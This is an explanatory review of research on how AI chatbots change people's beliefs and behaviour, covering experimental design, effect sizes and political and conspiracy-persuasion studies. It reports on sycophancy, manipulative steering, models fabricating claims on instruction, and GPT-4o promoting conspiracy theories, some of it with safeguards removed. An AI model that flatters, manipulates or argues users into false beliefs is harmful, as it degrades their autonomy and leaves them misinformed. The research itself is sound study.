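# Measuring how AI systems change beliefs and behaviour, in adults and in minors

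## What counts as AI influence and how an effect is estimated

AI influence is a change in what people believe, favour or do that results from interacting with an artificial intelligence system. These systems are mostly chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in text or speech. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a statistical model that has learned from a vast body of text to produce plausible replies. Many experiments treat a chatbot like a canvasser who argues a case, but it can also flatter people, put options in a certain order, or keep someone company every evening for a year. To measure a chatbot's influence, researchers must decide what kind of change counts, identify which of these things the chatbot was doing, and estimate what the person would have believed, favoured or done without it.

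### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

A belief is what a person takes to be true, and an attitude is how far they favour or oppose something. An intention is their readiness to do a particular thing, and a behaviour is what they actually do. For example, a woman may believe that a flu vaccine will lower her risk of falling ill, favour vaccination, intend to have the injection on Thursday, and then have it. A chatbot might change any one of these without changing the others.

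*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes a "reasoned action" approach in which intention is the last mental step before an act. Three things shape the intention: beliefs about what the act will bring, the expectations of other people, and a sense of being able to do it. The glossary of *Health Behavior and Health Education*, a public-health textbook, adds Ajzen's condition that a favourable intention produces the behaviour only when the person has a strong sense of control over the behaviour.

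The chain breaks easily. The woman may be sure that the vaccine works but hate needles, or intend to go on Thursday and find the clinic shut. A subtler problem is that researchers may measure the attitude and the behaviour at different levels of generality. For decades, psychologists asked people about broad things, such as their job, their union or a minority group, and then watched for one narrow act. Ajzen and colleagues blame this mismatch for the early failures to link attitudes with behaviour. Someone's attitude towards vaccination in general is a poor guide to whether they will keep one appointment, and asking about keeping that appointment works better.

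The claim that a chatbot persuaded people is incomplete unless it specifies what changed. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that users may find an argument compelling but hold to their initial view, or may say that it influenced them but not act on it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of AI output that are likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive output uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making.

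*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restates the scheme more compactly for a large experiment at Google DeepMind. It defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason. Deception, which deliberately plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. The paper treats coercion, which removes options, and nudging, which rearranges them, as related to manipulation but not as forms of it.

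Other writers define "persuasion" more narrowly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses it to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which is roughly what El-Sayed and colleagues call rational persuasion.

How a person is influenced does not settle whether they end up right or better off. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments may persuade someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child who has a food allergy the cook has no way of knowing about. Conversely, a fitness coach may shame a client into exercise that does the client good. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore distinguish outcome harm, which follows from what a person comes to believe or do, from process harm, which is the damage that the method of influence does to a person's autonomy. An attitude scale measures neither, since it would show the same nine-point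 rise in agreement whether sound evidence or a false alarm produced it.

El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a coach may cite solid health research and mock the client's figure in the same session. Philosophers also disagree about where the boundary lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds clear cases that each of them misses. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, because the target almost always notices them. Defining it as trickery can also exclude nagging, which need not involve a trick, and defining it as pressure excludes pure misdirection. Experimenters avoid the problem by listing particular tactics,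 such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and counting those, so the quality of the count depends on which tactics they list.

### Four routes of influence

The most familiar way a chatbot influences users is by arguing for a position, such as lowering the voting age to 16. It offers reasons, examples and rebuttals until the user's view shifts or the conversation ends.

A chatbot can also influence people through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users whatever the merits. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists very different definitions that researchers have used: agreeing with false statements of fact, endorsing what a user did in a personal conflict, backing a user's existing politics, or failing to question how a user frames a request for advice. The chatbot doesn't need a position of its own in any of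 these cases. It may strengthen the views users already hold, and an average can hide that completely. Suppose half the users start at 30 on a 100-point agreement scale and half at 70, and an agreeable chatbot moves the first half to 20 and the second half to 80. The mean stays at 50, although every user has become more extreme.

Steering influences what a person chooses, and may leave their opinions unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, which are equivalent but affect the listener differently. A chatbot that recommends a hotel or a pension fund makes several such decisions about presentation in one reply. El-Sayed and colleagues list the usual techniques: anchoring (opening with a figure that makes the next one look large or small), defaults, decoys (a poor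 option that makes another look better), framing against a convenient reference point, and cherry-picking. They count these among the mechanisms of persuasion, whereas Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging from manipulation. For measurement, these labels matter less than the fact that users cannot report an influence they do not notice. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a paper on spoken conversations, raises the possibility that a model's accommodating tone could mask replies whose content pushes against the user's beliefs.

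The last route is repeated use over time. Someone who returns to a chatbot every day may grow attached to it, or start to consult it before anyone else, even if it never argues for anything. Sycophancy may strengthen these tendencies. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) argues that users who feel understood keep talking, disclose more and, over time, defer to the model's judgement. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) also warns of over-reliance and emotional dependency. These hypotheses concern slow changes, so they cannot be tested in a single conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that long use also allows persuasion in steps too small to notice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, research has shifted from the mass broadcasting of misleading content towards sycophancy and emotional exploitation.

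An argument-focused test is an experiment in which an AI argues for a stated position and researchers record the person's agreement soon afterwards. The researchers fix the position in advance, so the test does not cover chatbots that merely echo each user. They measure only agreement, so they miss changes in people's choices that occur without a change in opinion. They also stop after one conversation, before any habit could form. The size of the effect in such a test is therefore not evidence of how much chatbots influence people by echoing their views, changing their choices without changing their opinions, or forming habits.

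### From a change to an effect

Suppose researchers ask people how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that their city should ban cars from its centre. The average answer is 40. A chatbot then argues for the ban, and the average rises to 52. The chatbot may not have caused all of the 12-point rise, because people sometimes answer the same question differently the second time, even if nobody has argued with them in between. They may have had time to think, or they may have read the question more carefully.

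So the researchers need a control group, a second set of people who go through the same procedure without the argument. In this example the control group's agreement goes from 40 to 43. Whatever caused those 3 points was presumably at work in both groups, and the treatment effect, the average difference that the AI's argument made, is what remains:

(52 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 12 − 3 = 9 points.

Participants sometimes guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Subtracting one group's result from the other's may not remove this effect, because people who have just heard a case for the ban can guess more easily than people who have not.

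The subtraction also requires the two groups to be similar at the start. If people chose their own group, those who enjoy arguing with chatbots would mostly end up in the same one, and they might be easier or harder to influence than other people. Assigning each participant at random, as if by coin toss, makes group membership independent of such traits. With enough people, the groups will be similar in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure, apart from chance differences.

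The meaning of the 9 points depends on what the control group does in the meantime. If its members do nothing, the effect may include the novelty of talking to a machine at all. An active control, in which they talk to an AI about an unrelated, neutral subject, removes that novelty from the estimate. Other researchers give the control group something to read, as Akbulut and colleagues did with one-sided flip cards, so the effect is what conversation adds to reading. If a leaflet had taken people from 40 to 49, the chatbot's advantage over the leaflet would be 3 points. Both 9 and 3 would be correct, because they compare the chatbot with different alternatives.

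The 9-point effect is also an average. Every participant might have moved by 9 points, or a fifth might have moved by 45 while the rest did not change. The average covers only the people who took part, and an effect among paid adult volunteers may not hold for other adults. It is even less certain to hold for children, whose judgement is still developing.

### Reading the numbers

Percentage points measure the gap between two percentages. If 43% of the control group and 52% of the AI group sign a petition, the gap is 9 percentage points, and the relative increase is about 21%. Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of signing are 52 to 48 in the AI group and 43 to 57 in the control group, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.44. This sounds like a much larger effect than 9 percentage points, although both describe the same result.

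To standardise an effect, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. If the standard deviation on the car question is 30 points, an effect of 9 points becomes 0.3, usually written d = 0.3. This allows comparison between studies that use different scales, but the same 9 points would be d = 0.6 among people whose answers spread half as widely.

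A confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data, allowing for chance. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30, the 95% interval around an effect of 9 points runs from about 5 to 13. With 50 in each group, it runs from about −3 to 21, which includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The 95% means that if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. The interval doesn't account for problems such as a badly worded question or a poorly chosen control group.

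Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses, outcome measures and analysis plan before they see the data. Without it, a team could measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that appeared to change. At the conventional 5% significance threshold, about one in twenty outcomes will appear to change by chance even if the AI has no effect.

### Kinds of evidence

Short randomised experiments can show whether a conversation changes someone's answer or prompts an immediate act. Trials that assign people to a pattern of use for weeks can measure effects on habit, attachment and reliance, but they cost more and lose participants along the way. Model tests often involve no human participants. Researchers give a chatbot prepared prompts, or have it talk to a simulated user (another language model playing a person), and count how often it flatters or manipulates. These tests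 can show how a model tends to behave, even before its release, but they can't show how that behaviour affects people.

Records of real use, such as chat logs, show what people ask and how systems reply, but the people in them chose to use the system and were not randomly assigned to it. Surveys can cover whole populations and measure feelings and habits that logs don't contain, provided that people noticed them and remember. Case records, such as court filings and clinical reports, describe one person in detail. They can show that a kind of harm is possible, but they are poor evidence of how common it is or what the person would have done without the chatbot.

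Ethics also limits what evidence researchers can collect. Akbulut and colleagues regard it as indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment on people, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites ethical concerns as an obstacle to studying manipulation in realistic settings. Researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to be harmed, so evidence on the gravest outcomes has to come mostly from logs, surveys and case records. These sources either lack a comparison group or require researchers to justify the one they use.

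## Attitude change after a single conversation

Research teams have used similar procedures to test whether a chatbot can shift people's opinions by arguing, mostly about politics, with tens of thousands of adults. The tests show fairly consistently that it can. Researchers agree less about why it works, and about whether it works as well for false claims as for true ones.

### The standard test

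Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a typical design. Each participant read a statement about British policy and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 on three questions, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a persuader or to an active control, a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. The persuader, either a person or an AI, argued for the statement in text. The two sides took strict turns for up to 10 rounds, and the median conversation lasted 6 rounds and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human. Afterwards, participants answered the same three questions again.

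Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if participants stay to the end. If participants who resent being lectured leave before the second rating, those who remain will look more persuadable than the original group was. In the three experiments on attitudes, between 4% and 5% of participants left before the second rating, and in two of those experiments the rate differed between conditions. When Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated their results under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, AI was still more persuasive than human persuaders.

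### What the first rating is for

The usual analysis is a regression, an equation that predicts each person's second rating from several things at once:

second rating = a + τ × treatment + b × first rating + issue + error

Treatment is 1 for people who heard the argument and 0 for the control group, so τ is the treatment effect. The issue term accounts for some policies being more popular than others, and the error is what the other terms don't predict.

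Randomisation already deals with bias, so researchers use the first rating to remove noise. People start from very different places, and most of that difference is still there a quarter of an hour later, when it can hide a shift of a few points. Suppose that both ratings have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation), σ², and that the correlation between them is ρ. Subtracting b times the first rating from the second leaves a variance of

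σ²(1 + b² − 2bρ).

With a correlation of 0.8, ignoring the first rating (b = 0) leaves all of the original variance. Subtracting it (b = 1), as a simple before-and-after difference does, leaves 40%. The regression uses the value of b that leaves the least variance, b = ρ, which leaves σ²(1 − ρ²), or 36% of the original.

The sample needed for a given precision shrinks in the same proportion. In the earlier example of a city-centre car ban, answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, and 500 people in each group gave a 95% interval of about 4 points either side of the estimate. If the equation includes the first rating, 180 people in each group give the same interval.

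Hackenburg and colleagues also included a separate term for each persuader and each participant in their statistical model, because many people took part in several conversations. Without those terms, the model would treat twenty conversations with one skilled debater as twenty independent pieces of evidence about debaters.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word message instead. Conversation changed opinions more than the message did, by 2.9 points (41% more) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52% more) with GPT-4.5.

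Larger models were slightly more persuasive. The researchers measured size by the computing used in a model's initial training and estimated that a tenfold increase added 1.6 points. The cleanest evidence came from open models that they had given identical conversational training, where the gain was 1.8 points. Among commercial models, the trend was weak and uncertain, at 0.3 points with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers predicted for a hundredfold increase in computing.

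The two versions presumably differed in post-training, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a particular kind of assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of using post-training to make models more persuasive. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added an average of 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 points for commercial ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

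The chatbots' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the other person's views, and moral reframing, which ties a position to values the person already holds, have a good reputation among campaigners, but both did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive.

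### AI against human persuaders

A 10-point effect is hard to judge without knowing what a capable person could achieve in the same chat. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited five groups of human persuaders and offered most of them prizes, with up to £1,000 for the best performer. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy statements that everyone argued for.

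| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best performers among 1,154 entrants to a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
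| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After using it, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The last two rows of the table come from slightly different calculations. When the researchers estimated AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points.

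The researchers found no exceptional individuals hidden by the averages. The highest of their 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To remove this advantage, the researchers added a condition in which the AI had to wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. In that condition, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

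This is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write, and against the idea that it had special insight into its listeners. The experiment changed speed and length together, however, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The platform also disabled pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. People who could use prepared answers, such as campaign staff, might have done better.

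### Campaign advertisements and voters

Advertisements are a more realistic comparison for chatbots than world-champion debaters, whom few campaigns could use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models at or near the frontier in 2025, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who supported letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5.

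The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, and the researchers used an estimate from one of their earlier experiments instead. That estimate was 9.7 percentage points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' effect was larger than both, at 13.6 points.

These percentages count people who moved into support, or into opposition on the minimum wage, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. The chatbots also wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns, several times what anyone can say in a one-minute video. The control group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page, so the estimate includes any effect of chatting with a machine. The result can help someone choose between a chatbot and an advertisement, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is more persuasive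 per minute of attention.

Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok 4 was generally the least. The gap was clearest on the minimum wage in the later experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted attitudes by 16.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 10.7.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, studied elections instead of policies. According to Chen and colleagues, the study used 12 models across three elections and compared the results with advertising effects from other people's experiments. This comparison is looser than one within a single experiment, because the participants and the setting differ as well as the message.

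### Claim density

The leading explanation for AI's persuasiveness is claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The same pattern appeared among people in the 2026 experiments. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. With the number of claims controlled for, there was no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders. Slowing and shortening the AI's messages cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense of being understood also fell, but only by about half as much.

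A prompt that asks for more facts may also change a model's tone, structure and confidence, so none of this proves that the claims themselves persuade people. A more direct approach is to remove one element at a time, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did in *Just the Facts*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100, then had GPT-4 argue against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points from about 80.

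The researchers then varied the procedure. They warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. In other versions, they told the AI to inform rather than persuade, or to be brief. They also changed when participants gave the first rating and how the statement was worded. Belief fell by 9 to 14 points in each of these versions. It fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, and relied on analogies and appeals to feeling. The researchers also report that, in experiments on the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, Lin and colleagues found chatbots were much less persuasive when they couldn't use factual claims.

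Chen and colleagues object that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at everything, including persuasion. They used the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) and found no overall benefit. The prompt seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it roughly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20 percentage points to 11. They also rated the content of 4,790 conversations and found no clear relationship between attitude change and the use of named sources and numbers. Suggestions for action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association with attitude change. This may be because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone whose attitude is already changing.

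In the brief version tested in *Just the Facts*, the AI wrote half as many words and made about 18 claims instead of 26, yet belief fell by at least as much. This also seems to count against claim density as an explanation, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. In the speed-and-length experiment, cutting claims by two-thirds reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points. If persuasion depends on proportional changes in the number of claims, going from 26 to 18 should reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points, far too little for *Just the Facts* to detect. Together, the results are strong evidence that relevant facts are necessary for a large effect. There is weaker evidence that adding more facts always helps, and it seems to depend on the model.

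### Personalisation and dialogue

Many people have worried that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each individual, but studies appear to conflict on whether tailoring helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with GPT-4 and about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on controversial topics in schools. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their age, religion, income, party and other characteristics. Both kinds of message worked, with most treatments moving attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the researchers found no clear advantage for tailoring. However, *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) and *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported that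 personalisation did help.

Much of the conflict may arise because the effect is too small for some studies to detect. Across three methods of personalisation, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain that small. With the variability of the car-ban example, an experiment would need roughly 27,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The evidence therefore fits a small average benefit from giving a model someone's profile. It doesn't rule out larger benefits from other kinds of information, such as a record of what has persuaded that person before.

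Personalisation can mean tailoring a message to who someone is or to what they have just said. Any competent chatbot does the second as soon as the user replies, so an experiment that gives the chatbot a user's demographic profile measures what the profile adds to this tailoring.

Studies disagree about whether dialogue persuades more than a single message. It probably does, but a single good message achieves most of the effect. Argyle and colleagues found that a six-turn conversation was no more persuasive than one message, but the 41% advantage found for GPT-4o in the larger British experiments would have added only 1.0 to 1.6 points to the effects Argyle's study measured. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that one message addressing a participant's particular conspiracy belief achieved about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. The corresponding figures from the British experiments are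 71% and 66%, both within the uncertainty of that estimate.

### Whether truth has an advantage

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether true claims persuade people more than false ones. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

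In the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all safeguards from GPT-4o. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where they instructed it to. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than did those who heard the case against it.

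The experiment had no control group because belief had barely moved after unrelated chats in earlier experiments. The gap of nearly 26 points between the two conditions is reliable without one, but the estimates of how much promoting the conspiracy raised belief and how much debunking lowered it are not. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. The same drift here would mean that promoting the conspiracy added 15 points and debunking it removed fewer than 11. The drift was probably smaller, since these participants began near the middle of the scale, but correcting for any downward drift would still increase the estimated effect of promotion and reduce that of debunking.

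Truth did have some advantages. Debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. Debunking also had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while promotion had little effect. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level.

The biggest difference came from a change to the AI's instructions. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of plainly false claims in its case for the conspiracies fell from 23% to 6%, and the average rise in belief fell to 4.6 points. Debunking still reduced belief by 11 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. On average, limits on what the model would say therefore protected participants from false beliefs much more than their own judgment did.

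The political experiments had similar results. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information and 78% of the time under other prompts, perhaps because a model pressed to make many claims runs out of true ones. The inaccurate claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

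### What the test leaves out

In the standard test, participants agree to talk with a chatbot for several minutes and are paid to do so. Few campaigns can count on that much attention. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political discussions outside a survey. The effect on participants is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a population in which most people never start such a conversation.

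Participants also hear from only one persuader and give their second rating before anyone can argue the other side. In an election, opponents would be arguing too, perhaps with the same model. Researchers often pick issues on which opinion has room to move, as Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did for their first set. A view that someone shares with their family and church may be harder to shift. In the political experiments, the persuader was a stranger or a machine, so the results provide little evidence about advice from a friend.

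The second rating comes within minutes of the conversation, so it cannot show whether the new opinion will last. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had gone. In a separate experiment on donations to charity, the same team tested whether people would also act.

The test also misses much everyday advice because researchers choose the position in advance. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister may change their mind, but there is no statement to measure the change against.

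## Whether measured change is real, lasting and an improvement

A participant who agrees more with a statement after a chat with an AI may have changed their mind, given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or clicked without much thought. A real change may still fade within weeks, and even a lasting one may leave the person no better informed. Researchers need a different test for each possibility.

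### Demand effects and careless answers

Correctly guessing what the researchers hope to see is not enough to produce a demand effect. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cites a framework by Corneille and Lush that distinguishes between knowing the hypothesis, wanting to comply with it and having a strategy for doing so.

Researchers can test whether participants answer to please them by telling some participants the hypothesis. If people do answer to please, those who know the hypothesis should show a larger effect. According to *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Mummolo and Peterson tried this in 2019 with more than 12,000 people, and the treatment effects did not change. That study predates today's chatbots, but *Just the Facts* included a similar test with AI. Participants were warned that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by about as much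 as without the warning.

Researchers can also hide the purpose of a study. *Can Humans Detect AI?* used a cover story that was true but broader than the hypothesis, then asked participants what they thought the study was about, so that the analysis could exclude anyone who had guessed. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) embedded the persuasion in a writing task, in which participants wrote about social media with a model whose suggestions leaned towards one view. The paper concedes that some participants may have adapted their answers to what they thought the study was about, but argues that this does not threaten its results.

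Asking people to rate their view before the treatment can affect how they rate it afterwards. They may want to look consistent, or may take the second question as a suggestion to change their answer. Researchers can ask for the first rating days earlier, place it among unrelated questions, or leave it out for a random half of the sample. If the treatment effect is the same in both halves, the first question did not cause it. In *Just the Facts*, changing when participants gave the first rating made little difference.

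Another way to check whether participants are changing their answers to please the researchers is to look at the people most likely to do so. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021) tested training in Pakistan that taught people about the harm fake news does. Participants who wanted to please the researchers might have started calling everything fake, including true stories. The researchers looked at people prone to giving socially desirable answers and found no sign that the training made them especially likely to reject true news.

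Careless answers usually distort results less. They add noise to both groups, which dilutes a treatment effect instead of creating one. They become a serious problem when the first answer determines which side the AI argues. Suppose people click at random on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI argues against whatever side they chose. Among those who first clicked above 50, the first click averages 75 and the second averages 50, so they seem to have moved 25 points towards the AI's position. This is an extreme case of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. A control group removes the false effect only if researchers split and score its answers in the same way.

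Contacting participants again after a delay helps with both problems. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please. This seems right, but only for the part of the effect that lasts. The part that disappears may have been a real change of mind that faded, or participants may never have changed their minds.

### How much remains

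Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) re-contacted British participants one month after they talked to GPT-4o about politics. In the two chat conditions, 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed participants for two months in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) and concluded that the fall in belief had lasted.

The longest follow-up found that most of the persuasive effect had faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone who had talked to an AI or human persuader in their experiments, and 2,782 people rated the same policies again, most of them after about 10 months. Among these respondents, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.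 AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. The donation effect had also faded. The team had preregistered the original experiments but not this follow-up.

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, though the interval runs from 3% to 26%. If 40% of an effect survived each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The two follow-ups involved different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect is lost early and a small remainder fades slowly.

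Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect fades faster than the human one. They had reason to expect that it would, because long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and attitudes adopted with little scrutiny tend not to last as long. Nobody knows whether further conversations would sustain an effect or add to it. Because the effects fade this much, the answer matters a great deal for influence outside the laboratory.

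In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report no fading. They asked 53 people, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, to rate immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant discussed four acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. 47 participants rated the acts again after 14 to 16 days.

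When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average immorality rating of the acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the chat and was 6.8 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the ratings of 26 participants rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the control acts hardly changed. A small overall shift in how severely people wanted to punish the offenders was gone after two weeks.

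Here the chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below, so regression to the mean would move both sets of ratings in the direction the chatbot argued for. The control acts cannot correct for this, because their average of about 5.5 mixes high and low first ratings. If two ratings of the same act correlate at 0.8 and drift back towards that average, regression alone would lower the high ratings by about 0.4 points and raise the low ones by about 0.4. That would account for most of the immediate shift towards leniency and about a third of the shift towards strictness. Ratings two weeks apart usually correlate less well, so the false effect would also grow over that time. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. Even so, a sample of 53 that shows no fading is weak evidence against much larger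 studies that found substantial fading.

### People who do not come back

A follow-up can measure only those who return. Suppose an AI's argument for a car ban has no lasting effect but annoys opponents of the ban, and half of them skip the follow-up survey. If half of each group began with a support score of 20 and half with 60, the control group still averages 40 at the follow-up. The AI group averages 47 because a quarter of its members, all opponents, have dropped out. The comparison therefore shows a lasting effect of 7 points that does not exist.

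Adjusting for the first rating would catch this error, since the missing people were already different at the start. Researchers can adjust for other traits by reweighting. If 60% of older participants return but only 30% of younger ones, each older returner counts as about 1.7 people and each younger one as about 3.3, which restores the original mix of ages. But researchers can reweight only for what they have measured. If people stay away because they have gone back to their old opinion and feel foolish about it, weighting by age or politics won't reveal that.

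Bounds show how much missing follow-up data could change the estimated effect. The usual version, Lee bounds, deals with groups that return at different rates. If 60% of the AI group and 50% of the control group return, a sixth of the AI group's returners would not have returned had they been in the control group. Researchers don't know which ones these are, so they calculate the effect twice. Removing the sixth with the highest ratings gives the lowest plausible effect, and removing the sixth with the lowest ratings gives the highest. With a standard deviation of 30 points and roughly bell-shaped ratings, an apparent effect of 9 points could be anything from 0 to 18. The method assumes that the conversation doesn't make some people more likely to return and others less likely.

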